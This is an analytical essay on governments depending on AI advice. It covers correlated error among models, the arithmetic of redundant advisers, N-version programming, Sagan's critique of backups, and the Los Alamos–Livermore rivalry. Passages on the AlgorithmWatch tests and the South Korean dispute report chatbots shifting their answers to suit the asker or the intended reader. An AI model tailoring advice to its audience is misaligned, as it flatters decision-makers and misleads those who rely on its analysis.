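# Competing analysis and duplicate advisers as safeguards for governments that rely on AI advice

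## How governments could come to depend on one source of AI advice

Governments have long guarded against bad advice by asking more than one adviser. A head of government hears from a foreign ministry, a defence ministry and one or more intelligence services, and expects a mistake by one to show up as a disagreement with the others. This check is less reliable when officials in all of them draft their advice with the same artificial intelligence (AI) models, or with models similar enough to make the same mistakes. One proposed safeguard is deliberate duplication, in which the government pays for a second answer to the same question, from people who work without the AI or from a different model, knowing that the two answers will usually agree.

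In a hypothetical case, a rival state moves two armoured brigades towards a border. The defence, foreign and interior ministries each send the cabinet a paper concluding that the brigades have come for an annual exercise and will go home within a month. Ministers treat the matter as settled because the three departments seldom agree. They do not know that an analyst in each department pasted the same reports into an AI assistant and asked what the movements meant. The three assistants run on similar models, and all three answers relied on the exercises of earlier years and left out the field hospitals that the brigades had brought this time. The cabinet therefore has something closer to one opinion than the three it believes it has.

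An *advisory monoculture* is a state in which a government's advisers all depend on the same or similar AI models. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field planted with one variety. An advisory monoculture is harmful because it leads to *correlated error*, the tendency of advisers to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way. Three students who each misremember a date will usually write down different dates, and their teacher will notice the disagreement, but if all three copied from the same faulty textbook, their answers will agree and the teacher will have less reason to suspect a mistake.

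*Redundancy* means keeping more than one person, team or system able to do the same job, so that one can catch another's failure or take over from it. The cabinet nominally had redundancy, since any of the three ministries could have interpreted the troop movements. It did not have *competitive analysis*, in which two or more teams work separately on the same question and may disagree. A government can get this separation from an *independent human team*, whose analysts reach a written judgement without using the AI or seeing its answer. It can also try *model diversity*, which means using AI models that differ in ways that make their errors less correlated. Buying from several companies does not guarantee this diversity, because researchers have found that models from different makers often share mistakes.

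### What governments already do

Evidence about how ministers use AI is patchy, and much of it is self-reported. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, collects several cases. In Britain, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected broader requests of the same kind as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks again, and repeats this four or five times.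 When AlgorithmWatch asked the ministry for his prompts, it replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

Official records probably undercount this kind of use, perhaps by a lot, because both statements can be true only if thinking about the ministry's business is not part of a minister's job.

Use by ordinary officials is easier to see, because departments announce what they buy. The British government's own tool, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office has turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Britain as a whole therefore does not rely on a single product. But product names are a poor guide to how many separate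 sources of advice a government has, because two tools with different names can run on the same model. Redbox was partly a layer of government software around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a model from Meta.

The largest documented deployment is military. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. The portal had more than one million unique users after two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a press release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). By June 2026 it had 1.5 million, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer reported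 more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

These numbers count people who used the portal, and much of their work there is paperwork. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT's role as document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the work at OpenAI gave the example of filling in travel forms. But legislators use reports to Congress to decide what to fund and what to question, so AI-drafted text is already reaching decision-makers under an official heading.

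For about its first eight months, the portal offered only Gemini models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 and cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude was also due to be added, but the plan collapsed because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted lawful use. The dispute also affected classified work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers. A contract dispute, rather than any assessment of whether the models make different errors, therefore determined which models American officers can consult.

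The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the three models on one portal as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Officials closer to the project gave other reasons. One told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor, which is redundancy in the sense of being able to replace a supplier. Another, in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted staff to be able to pick whichever they preferred for a task. Choosing a model for each task is sensible for productivity, but it means that each question still goes to one model and nobody compares the answers.

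The clearest case at cabinet level is the United Arab Emirates, which launched an AI adviser for its cabinet in early September 2026. The adviser is meant to make decisions faster, more accurate and more efficient, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). Two weeks later the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, held its first meeting using an "agentic" AI platform, meaning software that can carry out tasks in several steps on its own. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes there. The AI Cabinet Committee that Britain's prime minister announced on 30 November 2026 is a different case, because its role is to make policy about AI rather than to use it.

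### The South Korean dispute

On 21 October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published a chatbot's answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Lee had decided to have the heads of the Prosecution Service and the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attend cabinet meetings. Critics had objected because the agency might one day have to investigate the president or the cabinet. According to the answer Lee posted, this objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority.

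Opposition politicians then put their own questions to the same chatbot, as Yi (2026) recorded in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and received a warning that it could create that impression. Two party colleagues also criticized Lee. Yoon Sang-hyun reported to a parliamentary audit Gemini's answer that regular attendance was inappropriate, and Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The president's office replied that Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. Lee added that the post was meant to expose flaws in the critics' logic, not to fill a gap in the president's own knowledge.

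The defence is plausible for questions of fact, such as whether a statute places an agency under the president, which anyone can look up. But whether the agency's head should therefore sit in cabinet is a judgement, and a single model produced arguments for both sides within days.

Ministries that share one model may still get different answers from it. AlgorithmWatch researchers tested language models with the sort of request that an official might write. In one test, changing the politician who was to receive the briefing from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports", although the prompt had asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small, and in other cases a similar change made no difference. Still, they suggest two ways in which a shared model can mislead a cabinet. The answers may converge and look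 like consensus if officials phrase their questions alike, or diverge and look like healthy debate if each ministry writes for its own minister. In either case, ministers would learn more about how their officials phrased the question than about the issue itself.

The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) answered a Korean journalist's questions about the affair in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* Bryson put most weight on the people around a leader, arguing that the more powerful the office, the more its holder needs a network that holds that power to account. For difficult questions in academic work, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. A cabinet would find this harder, because few defence ministries will give a report on troop movements to a foreign company's chatbot. Bryson also lists espionage among the considerations in sensitive settings.

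### What remains speculation

No case described so far shows a cabinet that made a wrong decision because its advisers all relied on one model. The closest is the set of tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers inferred a formula from the published rates and found that several chatbots offered the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which retells the story, says it is impossible to prove that the White House took the formula from a chatbot, since the formula was simple enough for a person to have thought of it unaided. The story is better evidence that different chatbots give similar answers than that the White House consulted any of them. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he personally used AI, he said he did, but when pressed on how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how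 he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

Other writers offer forecasts and warnings. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical "Presidential Model" built for the US president and presents its use as only a matter of time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems could amplify decision-makers' blind spots in a nuclear crisis. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, published in TIME on 8 November, sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Yarhi-Milo's warning has the most support, because in both the Korean dispute and AlgorithmWatch's tests, answers shifted to suit the person asking or the person who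 would read them. If a leader's ministries all consult chatbots too, the leader may get the same assumption back several times, from what appear to be separate departments, rather than once.

### How US agencies record disagreement

The United States has a formal procedure for showing its leaders where their advisers differ. A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a major question, such as whether a foreign government is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Senior officials, military commanders or leaders in Congress can ask for one. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the work. One of its officers sets out the questions and assigns the drafting. The agencies comment on the draft, and their representatives then meet to argue over the text line by line, including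 how much confidence to express in each judgement. The heads of the agencies approve the final version. An agency that cannot accept a judgement may say so in the estimate, in a footnote or a passage under its own name, so the president receives both the majority view and the objection.

One regular participant is the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's intelligence agency, which has a few hundred staff and runs no spies or satellites. Its analysts read what the other agencies collect, along with reports from US embassies. They answer to the Secretary of State, so the director of the CIA cannot order them to agree with the other agencies. INR used its right to dissent in 2002, over aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy.

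The procedure works only if the agencies form their judgements independently before they meet. If analysts in every agency started from much the same AI draft, the agencies would still go through the estimate line by line and would still have the right to add a footnote, but they might have little left to argue about. Estimates are normally classified and GenAI.mil is not cleared for classified material, so those drafts would not come from that portal. But the Pentagon's hurried migration shows that commercial models are also used for classified work.

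### Three failures that need different remedies

Bad advice can reach a cabinet in at least three ways, and proposals for duplicate advisers often run them together.

Every adviser may be wrong at once, as in the case of the brigades. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several supposedly separate safeguards fail through one shared cause. For advisers, that cause may be a shared model or shared data. Three ministries that all relied on one mistaken satellite report would fail together even if none of them used AI. Comparing their papers would not reveal the error, because the papers would match. Adding a fourth ministry that uses the same assistant as the others helps very little. A government needs an adviser that the shared cause does not affect, and it has to know what the cause is to find one.

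A different failure can result from a single unchecked mistake. Suppose the foreign and interior ministries leave military matters to the defence ministry, whose analyst passes on an AI summary with the wrong arrival date for the field hospitals, and nobody else opens the original report. This failure is easier to prevent, since almost any competent second reader with time to check the sources would catch the error, and a colleague in the same office may do as well as a rival institution. GenAI.mil's users are exposed to it whenever they ask only their favourite model, however many others the portal offers.

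A correct warning may also fail to reach the people who make decisions. Suppose an analyst in the foreign ministry notices field hospitals at a military exercise and writes that the exercise is a cover for an attack, but the note ends up in an annex that no minister reads. This government already has an independent adviser, and adding more could even make things worse, because each new paper that supports the majority makes the lone objection look more eccentric. The analyst needs a route to the decision-makers, and they need some obligation to answer. A dissenting footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate provides such a route, but the president may still not read it.

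After a disaster, the three failures look much alike from outside, because in each case the cabinet expected a military exercise and the result was an invasion. Any rule that requires duplicate advice therefore has to specify which failure it is meant to prevent. A right of dissent doesn't help when nobody in the government disagrees. If an analyst did disagree but the note was put in an annex, adding a second AI model doesn't solve the problem.

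## Calculating how much a second adviser adds

A second adviser protects a cabinet only on the questions that the first adviser gets wrong and the second gets right. The number of such questions depends on how often each adviser is wrong and how often both get the same question wrong.

Suppose that two advisers answer the same yes-or-no questions and that each is wrong with probability p. If one adviser's mistake gave no clue about the other's, both would be wrong with probability p × p, or p². Advisers with something in common are wrong together more often than this, and statisticians call the excess the covariance of their errors. It cannot be larger than p − p², because two advisers cannot be wrong together more often than either is wrong at all. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the covariance divided by this maximum, which can also be written p(1 − p). The chance that both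 advisers are wrong is therefore:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When ρ is 0, the advisers are independent and the formula gives p². When ρ is 1, it gives p, so the second adviser is only a copy of the first.

If two advisers are each wrong on one question in ten, p is 0.1 and p(1 − p) is 0.09. A cabinet that puts a thousand questions to one of them receives 100 wrong answers. The second adviser would repeat 10 of those mistakes (1% of all questions) if the advisers' errors are independent, 28 (2.8%) if the correlation is 0.2, and 79 (7.9%) if it is 0.77.

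The higher correlation, 0.77, is the average that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports between the forecasting errors of three commercial AI models. It serves here as an illustration, because the paper measured errors as gaps between a stated probability and the outcome, not as yes-or-no mistakes. The lower correlation, 0.2, is an assumed value for a human team working without AI. The nearest evidence is the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical between two human forecasters.

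### How many advisers a group is worth

Advisers often give numbers rather than a yes or no, such as the probability that the brigades on the border will attack. A government can then average the answers, and the benefit comes from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Statisticians measure the spread of an adviser's errors by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean error. If every adviser's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of an average of N advisers has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With n fully independent advisers it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of advisers*, meaning how many independent advisers would be worth as much as the correlated ones a government has:

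N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.18 advisers. A fourth raises that only to 1.21. Even a thousand such models would count as fewer than 1.3 advisers, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

If the fourth model is replaced by a human team whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of each remaining model, the pairs no longer share one correlation, so their contributions have to be added separately. The four advisers contribute 1 each, the three pairs of models contribute 2 × 3 × 0.77, and the three pairings of a model with the human team contribute 2 × 3 × 0.2, for a total of 9.82. Dividing N², which is 16, by that total gives an effective number of about 1.6.

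A simple average of the three models and the human team gives the human team only a quarter of the weight, while the three models give much the same opinion. A government could therefore do slightly better by dropping two of the models, since one model and one human team count as 2/1.2, or about 1.7, independent advisers. Keeping all three models and raising the human team's weight to about 45% would bring the figure to 1.8.

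These results assume that all the advisers are equally accurate, but a human team may be less accurate than the models. If its typical error (the square root of the variance) is one and a half times a model's, the simple average of all four advisers is worth 1.4 advisers. At twice a model's typical error, the average is worth 1.1, less than the three models achieve alone. Adding the human team stops helping when its typical error reaches about 1.9 times a model's. The results also depend on the assumed correlation. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.2, an equally accurate human team brings the total to 1.4 rather than 1.6. The higher correlation is a serious possibility because Spiro found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT existed, had much the same biases as the models, although the comparison covered only five subject areas. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the advisers share, and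 the formula does not account for such a bias.

### Averaging opinions and raising an alarm

Averaging estimates can hide the disagreement that a second adviser is hired to reveal. Suppose that three models each put the chance of an attack at 10%, and that a human team, having noticed field hospitals, puts it at 70%. The average is 25%, which matches none of the four estimates. Ministers who see only the average may order a modest precaution and move on, because they cannot see the gap that would give them a reason to ask what the human team knows.

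A second adviser therefore serves as an alarm. When its answer differs from the first adviser's, someone reopens the question. This catches an error if the first adviser was wrong and the second is right, but it is a false alarm if the first adviser was right. The table compares four possible second advisers on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The first adviser, an AI model, gets 100 of them wrong.

| Second adviser | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
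|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally accurate | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Human team, correlation 0.2, equally accurate | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| Human team, correlation 0.2, wrong twice as often | 56 | 156 | 44 |
| Another model, correlation 0.77, equally accurate | 21 | 21 | 79 |

When the two advisers are equally accurate, half of the alarms are false whatever the correlation. A low false-alarm count is therefore no sign of a good second adviser: the second model raises few false alarms because it seldom disagrees at all. The less accurate human team is wrong on 200 questions, yet it still catches more than twice as many of the first model's errors as another model would. (For advisers with different error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), which here comes to 4.4%.)

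Finding 56 errors takes 212 reviews, or nearly four per error, compared with two per error for an equally accurate team. Whether the work is justified depends on how serious the error would be. Four reviews are worth doing to avoid missing an invasion, but not to catch a mistake in a travel form. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can tell which adviser was right, and a hurried minister may not be able to.

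Majority voting is the yes-or-no counterpart of averaging. Suppose two models and the equally accurate human team vote on each question. The models are both wrong on 79 questions, and the vote adopts those wrong answers whatever the human team says, so it can correct at most 21 of the first model's 100 errors. It overturns a correct answer from the first model only when the second model and the human team are both wrong, which can happen on at most 21 questions. The vote suits a government that wants few interruptions, but one that fears a mistake shared by all its models needs the alarm.

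Engineers have long used alarms of this kind. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system in which two separate programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land by backup procedures. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. A cabinet facing two armoured brigades has no such state, because waiting is also risky, so it needs people with the time to find out why its advisers disagree.

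### Landau's case for duplication in government

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the usual view among administrators that two offices doing the same job are wasteful. His paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau took this as a model for public agencies, whose reformers were trying to remove all duplication.

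The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a designer could build a reliable system from unreliable components by adding enough of them. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Landau concluded that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" would yield "geometric increases in reliability". Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example about car brakes from Jonathan Bendor, a later writer on the subject. If each braking circuit fails one time in ten, two circuits fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand. Bendor stated that the circuits have to operate independently for this to hold.

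Landau's other argument doesn't depend on such a steep improvement. An organization reduced to the minimum number of parts has nothing to compare its results with, so it cannot detect its own errors. Landau therefore wanted agencies to try competing strategies separately and at the same time, as an experimenter would, according to the extracts in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog, which covers defence procurement, gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying its established supplier more than $400 million each on average. Nobody could have known how much lower the price could be until a second supplier, SpaceX, showed that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million.

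The argument about detection fits advice to governments better than the arithmetic does. A second adviser with a correlation of 0.2 still exposes 72 errors in 100. But extra advisers no longer each divide the remaining risk by ten once they share a weakness. Landau's own example of the airliner can illustrate this. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight, and fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, each of which could work the controls if the others failed.

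This was a common-cause failure, and adding backups cannot bring the overall failure rate below the rate of such failures. Suppose that on 5 questions in a thousand, a false report would mislead every adviser. Three otherwise independent advisers would then all be wrong on about 6 questions in a thousand instead of 1, and ten advisers would still all be wrong on about 5.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

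Software engineers once hoped to apply the arithmetic of Bendor's brakes example to programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the idea has attracted new interest because AI has made extra versions easy to write. The method relies on the assumption that people who work separately will make different mistakes, which Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test.

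Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and answered questions by email to avoid letting hints slip in conversation. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

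Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in theory but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The students had not copied from each other, but had misunderstood the same difficulty in the same way. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Working at different universities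 did not prevent shared faults either, since in a preliminary analysis every one of them affected programs from both universities.

Uneven difficulty alone can produce this result. In a set of 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard, a team that gets 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong makes 20 mistakes plus 80, or 10% overall. A second team with the same error rates, working separately, will share about 32 of those mistakes on the hard questions and hardly any on the easy ones. Both teams will therefore be wrong on about 33 questions, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation of their errors is 0.25. With a third such team, all three would be wrong on about 13 questions, whereas independent errors would leave only one. So even when a human team works without AI, we should not expect zero correlation between its errors and those of the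 models it checks.

Still, the experiment is a poor argument against having a second version. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. There were therefore roughly 36 times as many joint failures as expected, yet the second program would still have exposed about 98% of the first program's failures. Both results follow from the formula, because when p is very small, p² is so much smaller that even a correlation of about 0.02 accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

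The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. When supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, they pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. The correlation could be higher in government advice than in geometry, because analysts read the same reports and know what their superiors expect.

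Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in programmers' working conditions would do little to prevent shared faults. By analogy, giving two groups of analysts different offices or software would not be enough to prevent shared mistakes if both had the same training and read the same reports. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can establish that separate versions fail independently. Cabinets face a similar difficulty. The questions that matter most, such as whether a neighbour will invade, come up too rarely to measure a correlation directly, so any value of ρ for them has to come from more ordinary questions.

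### When a backup makes matters worse

So far, the worst a poor second adviser could do was add little. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that a backup can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. He was writing about the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, and described three ways this could backfire.

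An added component can introduce a new common cause of failure. In Sagan's example, quoted by Farnam Street, an extra jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, a rate far above that of any real engine but easy to calculate with, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 10% of flights. A second engine would lower the figure to 8.2%, but a third would raise it to 11.5%, because it would add more risk from explosions than it removed from stoppages. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis in deciding to give its 777 two engines instead of three or more. A second AI system could likewise add more risk than it removes if it needed access to the same secret files as the first and so gave an intruder another way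 to corrupt them.

Unlike brake circuits, people can also make less effort when they know somebody else is checking. Sagan called this social shirking, and the standard arithmetic leaves it out. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) made a related criticism of earlier research on duplicate agencies, which took the agencies' behaviour as given, although real agencies choose how hard to work.

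The effect can cancel the benefit of a second adviser whose errors are closely correlated with the first's. Suppose officials check an AI model's answer less carefully when they know a second model will review it, and each adviser's error rate rises from 10% to 15% as a result. At a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong on 12% of questions, so the cabinet would have been safer with one adviser and attentive officials (10%). At a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 4.8% of questions, and the second adviser is still well worth having.

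Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how much people slacken, which is an empirical question. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn changed only one assumption, so that each addition reduced individual effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and total effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a 5% reduction, it rose quickly to almost 100% and stayed there. No public data could show which version was right, so Bunn proposed using mock attacks to find out.

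Bunn also described an opposite effect. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. A larger force might have persuaded them to stay. Similarly, an analyst who doubts the official view may be more willing to put the doubt in writing if a second team is working on the same question.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is overconfidence, in which people take greater risks because they believe a backup will save them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both the primary and secondary rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had at first supported delaying the launch. In Sagan's account, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the secondary O-ring would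 seal the joint if the primary one did not.

There are other explanations. The official inquiry stressed the pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed rules and habits that had gradually made known dangers seem acceptable. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force, and its results supported Sagan's claims about common causes and shirking but not this mechanism.

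Ministers could nevertheless make the Thiokol managers' mistake when two AI models agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and both give the same answer. A minister who believed the models were independent would put the chance of error at 1.2%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the chance is 8.3%, so the second model's agreement reduces the original risk by less than a fifth.

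## Setting up a rival institution: Los Alamos and Livermore

For more than seventy years the US government has paid two laboratories to do nearly the same job. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 and grew into its rival. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, scientists at each laboratory have checked the other's warheads with calculations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Like a cabinet, they have to give advice about an event that they cannot stage to find out who is right.

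### Why the government founded a second laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller thought the best response was to build the hydrogen bomb, which draws most of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thought Los Alamos was not doing enough to build one, and lobbied for a second laboratory to compete with it.

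The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons research, resisted creating a second laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, names Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, as the two leading opponents. In the traditional account, the AEC cared more about improving existing bombs than about hydrogen bombs, and wanted above all to protect Los Alamos. Hacker, who was Livermore's historian, considers that account partisan and incomplete rather than wrong.

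The AEC's resistance began to weaken in late 1951, when the Air Force came out in favour of a second laboratory, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). It gave way once it was offered a cheap way to set one up. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, was already using a former naval air station at Livermore, where engineers were building a giant particle accelerator to make plutonium. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the AEC ended the programme in August 1952. But young Berkeley physicists had also used the site to prepare instruments for a Los Alamos bomb test in 1951, and their experiment had worked. Dean and Oppenheimer both later testified that having a site and staff already in place had helped to change their minds.

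The new laboratory opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 employees, about 50 of them still in Berkeley, and a budget of $600,000. Herbert York, its first director, expected it mainly to make measurements for Los Alamos while contributing some longer-range ideas of its own. The AEC had agreed to a small branch of a respected laboratory, which was much easier to accept than a full-scale competitor.

Livermore's novice designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. The physicist Paul Peercy told Congress that their first three tests failed (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA*, 2016). One explosion in Nevada in 1953 was so weak that it left a bent tower, which photographers recorded, and observers mocked the early designs as "fizzles". The laboratory still grew, and by September 1954 it had well over a thousand staff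 and a budget of $14 million, twice that of the year before. Its designs began to work in 1955, and in June 1957 the Navy chose it to develop the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. The government had therefore waited almost five years, and put up with some public embarrassment, before it had a second laboratory of comparable standing. According to Peercy, the failures also led scientists at the two laboratories to review each other's work much more.

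An article in Washington Monthly says historians believe the rivalry was worth the rancour because it gave the United States a hydrogen bomb sooner. The dates only weakly support this. Los Alamos had ignited a small amount of thermonuclear fuel in May 1951, sixteen months before Livermore opened, and Livermore's own hydrogen designs did not succeed until 1956. Livermore came too late to hurry Los Alamos along, though the prospect of a competitor may have done so.

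### How the laboratories divided the work

The standard study of the arrangement is a political science thesis, *Warhead politics* (Francis 1995), which asks why two laboratories with essentially identical missions took different approaches to developing weapons. Francis attributes the difference to the incentives created by what the armed services wanted, support in Congress for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab", and an informal rule that the laboratories should not duplicate each other. Although the system was built on duplication, this rule gave Livermore a reason to be different, since a laboratory that only repeated Los Alamos's designs would have had trouble justifying its budget.

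The government divided the work between the laboratories by weapon. In the 1960s Livermore developed warheads for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles and increasingly for the Air Force's intercontinental missiles, while Los Alamos kept many of the Air Force's bombs. By the end of the decade most of the warheads in the strategic stockpile were Livermore designs. In the 1970s Los Alamos won the warhead for the Navy's Trident missile, and Livermore won the one for the Air Force's MX. The laboratories held more than fifty design competitions during the Cold War, according to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015), and these competitions made warheads smaller, lighter and safer.

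Because the work was divided by weapon, each laboratory had to know how to design a complete nuclear explosive. A government that instead gives military questions to one ministry and diplomatic questions to another saves money, but neither ministry could redo the other's work.

Sandia, a third laboratory, makes the non-nuclear parts, such as the fuzes and electronics. Its main site is in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and it built a branch beside Livermore so that each design laboratory had its own partner. Peercy told Congress that the Albuquerque staff took on the culture of Los Alamos and the branch staff took on the culture of Livermore. The two groups had the same management but came to think differently because they worked with different people. This is encouraging for a government that cannot afford a second institution, though two separate teams could also become alike if they shared an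 office.

### Checking warheads without exploding them

During the Cold War, the laboratories could settle a disagreement with a test explosion. Now they rely on computer simulations of conditions that no permitted experiment fully reproduces. Peercy told Congress that the two laboratories' models give different answers and that nobody can be sure which is right.

These differences are useful. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), which Congress requested, notes that the laboratories use different computer codes and physics models, including different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. When their calculations agree, both laboratories have more reason to trust the result. When they disagree, scientists know to look for the cause and usually learn something about the weapon.

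The most thorough review, in 1996 and 1997, examined the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles that the government was planning to refurbish. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque site, the other from Livermore and Sandia's branch there. Under this *dual revalidation*, each team separately examined the design, past test records and years of inspection results, then judged whether the W76 still met its military requirements and which parts needed changing. Sandia kept two teams for the weapon's systems, but both drew mainly on Albuquerque for specialists in individual components, so a mistake by those specialists could have reached both reports.

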